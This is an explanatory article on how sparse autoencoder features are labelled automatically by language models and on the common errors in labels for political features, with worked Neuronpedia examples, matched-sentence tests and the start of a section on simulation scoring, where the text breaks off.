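# Reliability of automated labels for political features in sparse autoencoders

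## Sparse autoencoder features and how a language model labels them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a large language model as a sum of simpler parts, called features. A single SAE may have anywhere from a few hundred to tens of millions of features. People cannot read through that many, so a second language model usually writes a short description, or label, for each one. Most users of an SAE see these labels before anything else. Somebody who searches a public catalogue of features for "Republican" or "abortion" is searching the labels, and if they then use a feature to monitor a chatbot for partisan content, they are trusting that its label is right.

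Few studies have directly tested whether automated labels about parties, politicians, ideologies and contested issues are reliable. Most of the evidence concerns features in general, and some of it applies to politics better than the rest. Judging which evidence applies requires knowing what a feature is and how a language model labels it.

### What a feature is

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer produces a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called activations. Each layer also adds to a shared running total called the residual stream, and researchers often train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on that total.

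Many neurons, the units of a network that each output a single number, respond to several unrelated things, so no short phrase describes them. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a very small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages by which a browser asks for a web page) and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern across many neurons. These patterns overlap but seldom interfere with each other, because only a few concepts matter for any given token. On this view, each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of all possible activations, and the task is to find these directions, or features. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are really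 composed of such features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact.

An SAE searches for the directions by trying to rebuild the model's activity from a small number of ingredients. Its first half, the encoder, takes the activation vector $x$ for one token and computes a value for every feature. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, the value for feature $i$ is

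$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is a list of weights that the SAE has learned for this feature, $b_i$ is a learned constant, and ReLU turns any negative result into zero. The second half, the decoder, then rebuilds the vector:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The number $f_i(x)$ is the feature's activation, and the feature fires when this number is above zero. When it fires, the feature adds its direction, the vector $d_i$, multiplied by $f_i(x)$, to the rebuilt activity. The constant $c$ is the same for every token. The $n$ features together make up the SAE's dictionary, and $n$ is normally much larger than the number of entries in $x$.

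With so many features available, an SAE could rebuild its input almost perfectly without separating anything from anything else. Training therefore minimises two quantities together, averaged over a great many tokens:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert_2$$

The squared term measures how far the rebuilt vector is from the original. The sum is an L1 sparsity penalty, which increases with each feature's activation and so keeps most features at zero, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The penalty multiplies each activation by the length of $d_i$ because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to match, without changing the rebuilt vector. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries this way, the largest with about 34 million features. On an average token, fewer than 300 features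 fired, and the rebuilt vectors accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the model's activity. The features don't capture the rest, so even perfect labels would leave some of the activity undescribed.

The L1 penalty also has a side effect: it pulls all activations towards zero, including those that ought to be large. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, did away with it by using a rule called TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero:

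$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}))$$

In this formula $z$ holds the activations of all the features, $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ collects all their encoder weights, and $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ is a learned constant. The loss is then the reconstruction error alone. Researchers can choose directly how many features fire per token instead of adjusting $\lambda$ by trial and error. Gao and colleagues also got better reconstructions at the same sparsity. TopK also removes many weak activations. Another variant, JumpReLU, does something similar by letting a value through only if it exceeds a threshold.

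Weak activations matter for labels because a feature tends to match its apparent meaning best when it fires most strongly. Bricken and colleagues measured this for a feature that responds to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13 percent of the tokens in their data and 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature fired. That share was 25 percent where the feature was barely active and 98 percent at the strongest activations. A description of what the feature fires on therefore depends on which activation strengths one examines.

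### Where automated labels came from

The practice of having one language model label the parts of another began with neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in the older model GPT-2. In its summary of the work, OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, that the vast majority of explanations scored badly, and that GPT-4's explanations were worse than those written by humans.

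SAE features proved easier to label than neurons. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus explain 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then use each explanation to predict activations on text it had not seen. The features were significantly more interpretable on average. Searching the dictionaries by hand, the researchers also found features for Margaret Thatcher and Abraham Lincoln, which fired on descriptions of each person and on the relevant history, but they did not test any labels for these features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) then introduced an open-source pipeline that made labelling cheap enough to run on whole dictionaries.

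By late 2026 SAEs were no longer at the centre of the field. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described how Anthropic's team had moved over the previous year from its long-term programme of decomposing models into interpretable components towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Newer tools, such as the natural language autoencoders in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), turn an activation vector directly into text, without a dictionary of features. SAEs are still in use, however. Kevin Der and colleagues called them a valuable tool in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* in June 2026, and the public website Neuronpedia lets users search more than 50 million features and similar objects by label.

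### From a corpus to a label

Feature 100228 on Neuronpedia is a useful example of the labeling process. It is one of 131,072 features in a dictionary for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-IT, a chat model from Google DeepMind. The dictionary is part of the company's Gemma Scope collection. Models that write labels are called explainers, and two of them have labeled this feature. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini wrote "references to Republican figures and party dynamics", and Google's gemini-2.5-flash-lite wrote "Republican and conservative politics". They used Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* and *np_acts-logits-general* methods, respectively.

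Labelling starts with choosing a corpus, the body of text to search for the feature. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens from RedPajama-v2, a large collection of web text. In a 131,072-feature dictionary for Gemma 2 9B, on average 30 percent of the features in each layer fired no more than 200 times on that sample, and 15 percent never fired. When they switched to a version of the Pile, a public text collection closer to the SAE's training data, those figures fell to 15 percent and 1 percent. Label quality hardly differed between the two corpora, so the main reason to match the training data is coverage, because a feature that never fires cannot get a label from examples. Someone who plans to use the labels on campaign speeches or chat transcripts has a reason to prefer text of that kind, even if it covers fewer features.

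For feature 100228, Neuronpedia used 24,576 passages from the Pile, each 128 tokens long, or about 3.1 million tokens in total. Because the Pile dates from 2020, an explainer working from it will have no text about politicians who became known later, and probably little about small parties in countries the Pile covers thinly. This is an inference from what the Pile contains, since Paulo and colleagues did not break down their results by subject.

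Next, the researcher runs the model over the corpus, passes the activations at the chosen layer through the SAE's encoder, and records where each feature fires and how strongly. Passage length matters because the model's activations at each token depend on the text before it. Paulo and colleagues used passages of 256 tokens to save effort. With the 1,024 tokens used in training, the share of features that never fired dropped from 15 to 5 percent. The SAE behind feature 100228 also has a context size of 1,024 tokens, eight times the length of the passages on the feature's page. A feature that depends on a lot of earlier text, such as one that tracks a speaker's leaning over several paragraphs, would be less likely to fire in short passages.

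The record may contain thousands of places where a feature fires, and the explainer can receive only a few dozen of them. The selection of examples influences the label more than most other choices do. The strongest activations are the cleanest cases and tend to produce a short, specific label, but that label may leave out much of what the feature does. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a feature for the word "buffer" and its relatives. Given only the strongest examples, the explainer described the concept of a buffer as something that separates or protects, but given examples from the whole range of activations, it also picked up "buff" and the television character Buffy. A second model, given only the label, could tell passages where the feature fired from passages where it did not with 93 percent accuracy using the broader label and 74 percent using the narrow one.

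Sampling examples from the whole range of activation strengths can also produce a worse label. For another feature, the explainer produced a clear label about food and leftovers when given the strongest examples, with 89 percent accuracy. Given random examples from the whole range, it produced a confused label about prepositions and articles, with 54 percent accuracy, barely above guessing. On average, though, sampling across the range worked better, whether the researchers drew examples at random or took a fixed number from each band of strength. Bricken and colleagues had already used 49 examples from different bands, and Paulo and colleagues settled on 40. Adding more brought only slight gains.

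For example, a feature might fire most strongly on text about Republicans in the US Senate and more weakly on text about conservative parties abroad, such as those in Canada and Britain. A label based only on the strongest examples would describe the feature as being about the Republican Party, and users couldn't tell from the label that it also fires on text about the foreign parties.

The researcher then crops each example. Paulo and colleagues kept 32 tokens, with the activating tokens anywhere among them, while the method behind the gemini-2.5-flash-lite label keeps 24 tokens around the peak. Short snippets take little compute and let the explainer compare many examples at once. Paulo and colleagues found that changing the length slightly made no significant difference to label quality, but they expected poor labels for features that depend on longer contexts and left those for future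 work. Cropping may remove more useful context than average from political text, because 24 tokens will often include a politician's name but leave out who is speaking, in what publication, and whether the speaker approves.

Up to this point everything concerns the input, meaning the text on which the feature fires. Some methods also give the explainer the feature's promoted tokens, the words or word pieces that its direction makes more likely as the model's next output. The calculation takes one multiplication,

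$$W_U\, d_i$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix with which the model turns its final activity into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The tokens with the highest results are the promoted tokens. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, class this as an output-based explanation, as opposed to the input-based kind that relies on activating text. It is an approximation. The formula skips whatever the later layers do, and in Gemma 2 9B, 21 of the 42 layers come after the one to which feature 100228 belongs. Bricken and colleagues add that a feature may fire only where other features make the same tokens very unlikely, so that the promotion has little effect in practice.

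Including promoted tokens can help because some features make little sense without them. In *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, Lin (2025) describes a feature that Neuronpedia's older method had labelled as a mixture of locations, political words and code. The promoted tokens were all cities, and a method that included them labelled the feature simply "cities". An earlier write-up of the pipeline by EleutherAI, Paulo's research group, describes a similar feature that fired on various function words and punctuation and promoted "her", "she" and "herself".

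EleutherAI, however, found that giving the explainer more information did not significantly improve labels overall, and that models tended to focus on irrelevant details and become vague. Lin also acknowledged that a method based on token lists might miss subtler patterns in longer texts, although no example had been found by then. A political word in the list could make this worse, because an explainer that receives "Republican" among the promoted tokens can produce a plausible label without examining the passages closely.

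All this material goes into a prompt. The method of Bills and colleagues lists tokens one per line, each followed by its activation. Paulo and colleagues considered it more natural to show the whole passage, with the activating tokens in double angle brackets and their strengths underneath. They tell the explainer to write a short description without listing alternative interpretations, and allow it to skip uninformative examples. Short labels are easier to search and read, but asking for brevity also encourages the explainer to ignore the minority of examples that do not fit, and in a political label those could be the ones that matter. The np_acts-logits-general method gives few instructions and relies on the explainer's ability.

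Larger explainer models wrote better labels, up to a point. In tests by Paulo and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not do much better than the open model Llama 3.1 70B, and both did nearly as well as a human. Having the explainer reason step by step before answering took longer and did not significantly improve the labels. With Llama, the labels cost about 200 dollars per million features, or roughly 26 dollars for a dictionary the size of the one that contains feature 100228.

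Finally, a program extracts the label from the explainer's answer and stores it with the explainer's name and the code for the method, usually without human involvement. Neuronpedia's recent labels for np_acts-logits-general include one for a feature of the newer Gemma 3 model. The explainer, gemini-2.5-flash-lite, which also labelled feature 100228, returned its working notes, and the stored label runs to hundreds of words and breaks off unfinished. This failure is obvious, but a fluent label that is wrong goes through the same process and looks like all the others.

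### Reading the page for feature 100228

A feature's Neuronpedia page lists the labels, settings and statistics. These are the main entries for feature 100228 apart from its labels.

| Entry on the page | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | 20-gemmascope-res-131k | Layer 20, Gemma Scope, residual stream, 131,072 features |
| End of the SAE's name | average_l0_81 | About 81 features fire on an average token |
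| Architecture | jumprelu | A feature fires only above a threshold |
| Activations density | 0.163% | Share of tokens on which this feature fires |
| Positive logits | "Conservatives" 0.81, "Republican" 0.74 and others | Promoted tokens, with the size of the push |
| Negative logits | "RAIN" −0.39, "lluvia" −0.31 and others | Tokens that the direction makes less likely |

At this density, feature 100228 fires on about one token in 600. If 81 of the dictionary's 131,072 features fire on an average token, the average feature fires on about 0.06 percent of tokens, so feature 100228 fires between two and three times as often. That rate fits a broad subject like a major party better than a single politician.

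The positive and negative logit lists should not be read as two ends of a political scale. The most strongly promoted token, at 0.84, is "bootstrapcdn", part of a web address that programmers use, which has no evident connection with politics. The other nine tokens in the top ten are six forms of "conservative" and three of "Republican", with variants in capitalization and leading spaces counted as different tokens. The negative list consists mostly of words for rain in English, German and Spanish, not words related to Democrats, and its values are less than half as large as those on the positive list.

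The code beside each label indicates what information the explainer received. `oai_token-act-pair`, the method of Bills and colleagues, supplies only tokens and their activations. Neuronpedia's later version, `np_token-act-pair-logits`, adds the promoted tokens and asks for shorter answers. Neuronpedia's `np_max-act` supplies the tokens with the strongest activations and the text around them, and its `np_max-act-logits` adds the top ten promoted tokens. `np_acts-logits-general` also includes the top ten promoted tokens. Codes that begin with "eleuther" refer to EleutherAI's approach. One of these is `eleuther_acts_top20`, and its name suggests that it uses the twenty strongest examples.

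The gpt-4o-mini label mentions Republicans but not conservatives in general. Its explainer never received the promoted tokens, so the three forms of "Republican" among them are separate evidence for the label. This evidence is useful because, as Bricken and colleagues point out, SAE training takes no account of how a direction affects the model's output. The gemini-2.5-flash-lite label matches the promoted tokens more fully, but its explainer was given the list and may have taken "conservative" from it, so the match is weaker evidence. The difference between the labels can't be attributed to the method alone, because the explainers were also different models.

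Neither the labels nor the promoted tokens show whether the feature fires on Britain's Conservative Party, or on the word "conservative" in a phrase like "a conservative estimate". The promoted tokens only concern the model's output. A reader can first check the activating examples that such pages normally display. Neuronpedia also lets users run their own text through the model, so a reader can test whether feature 100228 fires on a sentence about a British election.

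## Common mistakes in labels for political features

The two labels for feature 100228 roughly agree, and the promoted tokens support both. Other political features on Neuronpedia have labels that contradict each other or fit the promoted tokens poorly. The same few mistakes seem to cause many of these conflicts, but nobody appears to have counted how often each one occurs among political labels.

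The nearest figure is for features in general. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports on a language model trained to describe features, whose descriptions a second model scored against existing automated labels. The researchers examined 100 descriptions that scored zero and traced 43.5 percent of these failures to the existing labels, which partly or wholly misdescribed the activating examples. Because they examined only failures, this is not the error rate of labels as a whole.

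### A word taken for an ideology

Several features of GPT-2 Small, the smallest version of GPT-2, have labels about political extremes. Neuronpedia labels one of them, feature 24102 in the layer 10 dictionary (10-res-jb/24102), "phrases related to political extremism, including both far right and far left ideologies". None of the ten tokens that the feature promotes most is political. They include "flung", "fetched", "away", "aday", "rier", "rowing" and "ce", which form words when "far" comes before them: far-flung, far-fetched, faraway, Faraday, farrier, farrowing and farce. This suggests that the feature's direction stands at least partly for the token "far".

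Feature 6-res-jb/5162 has the same problem. Neuronpedia lists "references to far-right political ideologies and groups" as one of its labels, and its promoted tokens include "fetched", "aday", "flung" and "enough". The pattern also appears for a feature from a separately trained GPT-2 dictionary, so it isn't specific to one training run. Another feature has two labels on Neuronpedia, one that mentions "the term 'far'" and one that refers only to political extremes.

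Promoted tokens can't establish what activates the feature, since they concern only its output. The feature might fire on every "far", only on "far" in phrases like "far right", or on extremist politics however the writer words it. Telling these apart requires activating examples and a few test sentences.

| Test sentence | Feature for the word "far" | Feature for "far" in political phrases | Feature for extremist politics |
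|---|---|---|---|
| The station is far from here. | Fires | Silent | Silent |
| The far-right party gained seats. | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| Neo-Nazis marched through the town. | Silent | Silent | Fires |

Density is another clue. Feature 24102 fires on 0.020 percent of tokens, and anyone with the corpus can compare that rate with how often "far" occurs. Some Neuronpedia pages, including the one for this feature, display "No Known Activations" instead of examples. Those pages also report densities above zero, so the message may be a display fault and doesn't prove anything about the feature.

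The evidence is more mixed for feature 5-res-jb/202, which Neuronpedia labels "references to the political right". It promotes "wing", "eous" and "ward", as in right-wing, righteous and rightward. "Righteous" again suggests that the feature responds to the spelling of "right". But the top ten tokens also include "winger" and "flank", which suit the political sense, and do not include "now" or "hand", which one might expect from a feature for "right" in all its uses. The label may be close to correct.

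A label about the far right can also be well supported. Neuronpedia lists the label "references to far-right political ideology" for feature 8-res-jb/7697, which promotes "extremist", "nationalist", "libertarian" and "militant". Someone reading only the labels could not tell this feature from feature 5162.

The mistake is easy to make because an explainer usually receives only passages on which the feature fires. If most of them contain "far right", a label for the word "far" and a label for the ideology fit equally well. Adding random passages on which the feature does not fire would not help much. As Paulo and colleagues point out, such passages are very diverse and unlikely to contain the same token, so the explainer cannot tell from them whether the feature fires on the token in general or only in one context. The explainer would need passages that contain "far" in non-political contexts.

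*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) includes a stricter rule for judging features. A language model reads ten typical strong examples, and a feature counts as conceptual only if one coherent concept best explains at least six of them and no surface pattern would be enough on its own. A feature whose ten examples all contain "far right" would fail, because the phrase alone explains them all. The rule also treats named entities as surface patterns, so a feature that fires reliably on "Angela Merkel" would fail, even though that name would be an accurate label.

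There is also a reason why an SAE might learn the word instead of the ideology in the first place. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, studied features that fire more on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. In their simplified model, the activation vector for a piece of reasoning is

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a stable cue, such as the recurring word "wait", and $g$ is random variation across $k-1$ other directions, which stands for the many ways of wording the same reasoning. The numbers $a$ and $b$ set the size of the two parts. Under an L1 penalty with weight $\lambda$, the expected squared size of what the sparse code keeps of the second part is at most

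$$b^2 \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

This bound shrinks exponentially as $k$ grows, while the cue is comparatively easy to keep. An ideology plausibly has the same structure, with endless possible wordings and a few recurring words, though this is an inference. Ma and colleagues present the model only as motivation for their experiments, since it leaves out how real SAEs are trained.

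Their experiments used six language models. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from other text, then inserted a few of each feature's strongest tokens into text that contained no reasoning. Between 45 and 90 percent of the features responded, counting effects as small as a fifth of a standard deviation, but in most of the combinations for the two Gemma 3 models, more than a third of the features showed a large effect. The same test would work for political features. For example, researchers could insert "far" into recipes and football reports and check whether feature 24102 fires.

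### Politics that one explainer sees and another misses

Some features have both a political and a non-political label. For GPT-2 feature 5-res-jb/2157, Neuronpedia lists "phrases related to political figures, particularly Donald Trump" and "instances of a specific character or symbol being used in the text". The promoted tokens partly support both labels. The top ten include "Republicans", "Obama", "Politics" and "CNN", but also "¹", "²" and "į", which in GPT-2's vocabulary stand for single bytes that the model combines into unusual characters. The feature might fire on a symbol that was common in political news, or it might combine two unrelated things. It fires on about one token in 180, which seems too often for a feature about a single politician.

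Neuronpedia lists three labels for feature 2899 in layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model: "political discourse focused on conservatism and economic policies" from gpt-4o-mini, "Political ideologies" from gemini-2.0-flash, and "'more' followed by political descriptors" from gemini-2.5-flash-lite. The token that the feature promotes most is "liberal", at 1.23, followed by "conservative" at 1.21, with "moderate" and "progressive" further down the list. Only one layer comes after layer 24, so the promoted tokens should be a fairly direct guide to the feature's effect. A user who saw only the first label would instead expect a feature for right-wing text.

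The label with "more" may be the most informative. If it is right, the feature fires on "more" when the model is about to write "liberal" or "conservative", not on the ideological word itself. The other labels would then describe what the feature predicts, and anyone using it to find ideological passages would mark the wrong tokens. However, as with feature 100228, the Gemini explainers may have inferred the political meaning from the tokens the feature promotes.

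Labels can differ even when the explainer models use the same method. For two more GPT-2 features, gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-4o-mini both used the method of Bills and colleagues. On feature 2-res-jb/22640, Neuronpedia has 'mentions of the word "Ab"' from the older model and 'the term "Abortion" across various contexts' from the newer one. This is likely because GPT-2 splits some long words into pieces, so the feature fires on "Ab" and the explainer has to infer the rest of the word. If the feature also fires at the start of "Abdullah" or "Abstract", the political label is wrong.

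Neuronpedia has two labels for feature 6-res-jb/1446, 'mentions of the word "Congress"' and "mentions of the Congress party". "The Congress party" would normally mean the Indian National Congress. In a corpus full of American news, most uses of "Congress" will refer to the US legislature, so unless the feature responds specifically to Indian politics, the second label would lead users to associate it with the wrong country.

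Asking a second explainer is therefore an easy way to find doubtful labels, but agreement between explainers is weak evidence that a label is right, because explainers that receive the same kind of evidence can easily make the same mistake. Neuronpedia has labels from gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-4o-mini for 1-res-jb/14026, another GPT-2 feature. Both labels are about the far right, although the feature's promoted tokens include "FAR", "fetched" and "away".

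### Style taken for party

In text by politicians, party correlates with many things other than ideology, such as the offices people hold, the places they represent and how they write. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) lists concepts that an SAE found in congressional speeches. Some concern policy, such as tax cuts for the wealthy, but others are "North Dakota or its communities" and "A person named Katie or Kathryn". A feature for North Dakota could separate the parties quite well if most of the speakers from that state in the sample belonged to one party.

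Two studies by the political scientist Wendy Tam show how this can happen with style. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 tweets that sitting members of the US Congress posted between September 2016 and February 2023. Tam ran them through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model from Meta, and at each of its 32 layers trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the author's party from the model's activations. At layer 18 the probe reached a cross-validated AUC of 0.935. This means that, given one Republican and one Democratic tweet at random, it would rank them correctly 93.5 percent of the time. The probe's weights define a direction $\hat\omega$ in the model's activity, and the partisan score of an activation vector $h$ is

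$$s = h \cdot \hat\omega$$

with positive scores on the Republican side.

Tam then trained a TopK SAE on the layer 18 activations from the tweets. The SAE has 32,768 features, of which 64 fire on each input. A second probe that used only these features reached an AUC of 0.911, so the SAE kept most of the information about party. Tam ranked the features by their weight in this probe and, for each of the top features, read the thirty tweets that activated it most strongly. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) used the same SAE to compare the chat model with its base model, the version before Meta trained it to follow instructions, on 84 short prompts.

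| Feature | Party of the strongest tweets | Tam's reading |
|---|---|---|
| 9036 | 30 of 30 Republican | Attacks on the Biden administration |
| 19268 | 30 of 30 Democratic | Progressive advocacy, voting rights |
| 27699 | 30 of 30 Republican | Opposition framing |
| 27872 | 29 of 30 Republican | Crime and inflation |
| 12677 | 28 of 30 Democratic | Social justice, abortion, guns |
| 32143 | 18 of 20 Republican | Formal, numbered format |
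| 7612 | 16 to 14 | High-conflict rhetoric from both parties |

Feature 32143 would be easy to mislabel as "Republican messaging". Its strongest tweets shared numbered items, lettered sub-points, cited statistics and the tone of a formal investigation, but covered subjects as different as the Afghanistan withdrawal, civil rights, Hamas and fentanyl. An explainer could reasonably choose the partisan label because nine in ten of these tweets came from Republicans, the feature's direction points to the Republican side of the probe, and the feature contributed more than any other to the chat model's partisan score on 83 of the 84 prompts. Tam concluded that Republicans in this collection simply used the format more often.

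Tam interpreted these features by hand and no automated explainer labeled them, so they only illustrate mistakes that an automated label could make. Tam's own interpretations also vary, describing feature 9036 as anti-Biden rhetoric in one study and "anti-administration rhetoric" in the other. The two descriptions lead to different predictions about whether the feature would activate on a Democrat's 2018 attack on the Trump administration.

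The format label for feature 32143 is also uncertain. The feature fired on Tam's prompts, which are sentence openings like "Evolution by natural selection is..." and contain no numbered points. This counts against a label about Republicans, but it doesn't fit a label about numbered lists very well either. Tam's explanation is that the chat model's learned tendency to give formal, structured answers is enough to activate the feature. Checking whether the feature responds to format or party would take Republican and Democratic tweets on the same subjects, each in a numbered and a plain version. A format feature would fire on the numbered tweets of both parties, while a party feature would fire on both versions of the Republican tweets.

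Ma and colleagues automated a similar check. A language model proposed what pattern a feature was detecting, then wrote texts with that pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrased the feature's strongest examples to keep the reasoning but change the wording. A text without reasoning counted against the feature if it produced more than half of the strongest activation in the original examples, and a paraphrase counted against it if it produced less than a twentieth of that activation. None of the 248 features tested, all of which had barely responded to inserted tokens, qualified as a feature for reasoning. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal academic phrasing. Whether partisan features would fail as often is unknown, but style was the main problem for them too.

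### A label that holds only for the strongest examples

Tam's feature 12677 seems to have a clear meaning if one reads only the thirty tweets that activate it most strongly, which are about social justice, abortion and guns. When Tam ran the 84 prompts through the base model, the feature fired on six. Three of these were about abortion, Planned Parenthood and the American Civil Liberties Union, but the other three were about a healthy breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car.

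The set-up may partly explain this. With a TopK SAE, even a prompt unlike anything in the training tweets activates 64 features, however weakly. Tam had also trained the dictionary on the chat model, where feature 12677 stayed at zero on all 84 prompts. In the base model, the consumer prompts activated the feature more weakly than its top tweets did, as one would expect from a poor match. Even so, anyone who relied on the label "social justice advocacy" to flag partisan text in the base model would have flagged advice about breakfast.

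Researchers had noticed the problem in a political case well before SAEs. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions, and found a neuron that responded to Donald Trump in photographs, caricatures and effigies. It fired more weakly for close associates such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, and for slogans and hats from Trump's campaign. The team collected about 650 images across the range of activation strengths and sorted them by hand. More than 90 percent of the images above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump, but the mixture was broader at lower strengths.

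The label "Donald Trump" describes the CLIP neuron's strongest activations well but the rest poorly. The weaker activations also carried information. CLIP had no separate neuron for most people, and the researchers concluded that the Trump neuron helped to represent Pence. Although this was a neuron in an image model, an SAE feature could behave similarly if the SAE's dictionary is too small to give each politician a feature. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature that was very specific at high activations but had many false positives at lower ones. It offers an undersized dictionary, of about 16,000 features, as one possible reason. Another possible reason is that the researchers' simple test for the pattern missed some genuine cases.

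Some pipelines still label features from the strongest examples alone. The one in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) gives the explainer the top ten sentences for each feature. The choice of corpus can make such labels even less reliable. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found that a neuron's strongest examples could show a convincing but illusory pattern, partly because any one dataset covers only a narrow range of possible sentences. They advised researchers to use several datasets. For a political feature, these could be news, social media posts, legislative speeches and ordinary consumer questions.

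A feature's density can show that its label is too narrow, even without examples. Feature 8-res-jb/7697, the one with convincing promoted tokens, fires on 1.638 percent of tokens according to Neuronpedia. Far-right ideology can hardly make up that much of a general web corpus. The promoted tokens also include "Liberal" and "evangelical", so the feature probably covers political and religious labels more broadly, and the far right may be among its strongest cases.

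A user can respond by ignoring weak activations, but this also discards some correct ones. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* makes this point about a feature for errors in computer code, which fired on many things that weren't errors. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss some real errors. A threshold high enough to exclude Pence from the Trump neuron would likewise exclude some less obvious pictures of Trump.

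### Subject taken for stance

Labels often blur the difference between a political topic and a position on it. A feature that fires on texts about abortion, for example, may not fire specifically on texts for or against it. For GPT-2 feature 7-res-jb/7463, Neuronpedia has one label that mentions only one side, "the topic of abortion and pro-life stances", and another that mentions both, "pro-life and pro-choice ideologies". The promoted tokens, which include "advocates", "rights", "activists" and "movement", could follow either "pro-life" or "pro-choice".

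Feature 9000 in layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B has clearer promoted tokens. Both of its Neuronpedia labels refer to "abortion rights", but the feature promotes "abortion", "abortions", the Spanish "aborto" and "miscarriage", which name the subject but express no position on it. Whether or not "abortion rights" is loaded wording, the labels have a factual problem, because a reader could take them to mean that the feature fires on support for legal abortion but not on opposition to it.

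Short excerpts and an unbalanced corpus both make the error more likely. If most of the corpus's texts about abortion came from one side, the strongest examples would come mostly from that side, even for a feature that tracked only the subject. Tam's feature 12677 could be an example. Of its 30 tweets, 28 were Democratic, which might reflect a position on abortion and guns or only who tweeted about them in a certain way.

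*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a language model to score users' messages and instructed it not to infer ideology from the topic alone. Under this rule, praising or condemning fascism counts as a stance, but asking what it is does not. An explainer could follow the same rule and mention a position only if the examples express one.

Matched texts provide a direct test. A researcher writes $n$ pairs of sentences that differ only in their position, such as "The group has spent years fighting to protect abortion" and "The group has spent years fighting to ban abortion", and adds to each pair a sentence of similar style on an unrelated subject. Let $a(x)$ be the feature's highest activation anywhere in text $x$, and write $x_i^+$, $x_i^-$ and $x_i^0$ for the supporting, opposing and unrelated sentences. Two averages then separate stance from subject:

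$$T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[a(x_i^+) - a(x_i^-)\right]$$

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\frac{a(x_i^+) + a(x_i^-)}{2} - a(x_i^0)\right]$$

A feature for the subject has a large $S$ and a $T$ near zero. A feature that fires only on support has a positive $T$ about twice the size of $S$, and one that fires only on opposition has a negative $T$ of that size.

The sentences should express the position before they name the subject, because a language model like GPT-2 or Gemma processes text from left to right, and its activity at a word can't depend on anything that comes later. In "Abortion should be legal" and "Abortion should be banned", the feature will have exactly the same activation on the first word. If that is the highest activation in both sentences, $T$ will be zero whatever the feature tracks.

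Vocabulary can also mislead, because each side has its own phrases. Some of the pairs should swap them, so that an opponent of abortion attacks "abortion rights" and a supporter criticises the "pro-life movement". If the feature responds to the phrases rather than the positions, a label about stance would be wrong. Similarly, texts by Democrats who oppose abortion and Republicans who support it would help show whether the feature responds to stance or party.

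## Scoring a label by simulation, detection and fuzzing

Matched sentences work for a handful of political features, but nobody can write them for all 131,072 features in a dictionary like the one that contains feature 100228. Automated pipelines therefore give each label to another language model, the scorer, which uses it to predict where the feature fires without seeing the feature's activations. The label's score is higher when the predictions are closer to the actual activations.

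A label can fail this test by being too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". A label that mentions only the word "stop" is too broad because it covers every text on which the feature fires (high recall) but also many others (low precision). A label that mentions "stop" only after "don't" is too narrow because it misses the cases after "won't" (high precision, low recall). The scoring methods differ in how well they detect each failure.

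### Simulation

OpenAI introduced simulation in its 2023 work on the neurons of GPT-2. The scorer reads the label and a text, then predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the Pearson correlation between these predictions and the true activations. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, writes it as

$$r = \frac{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar a)(\hat a_{st}-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(\hat a_{st}-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

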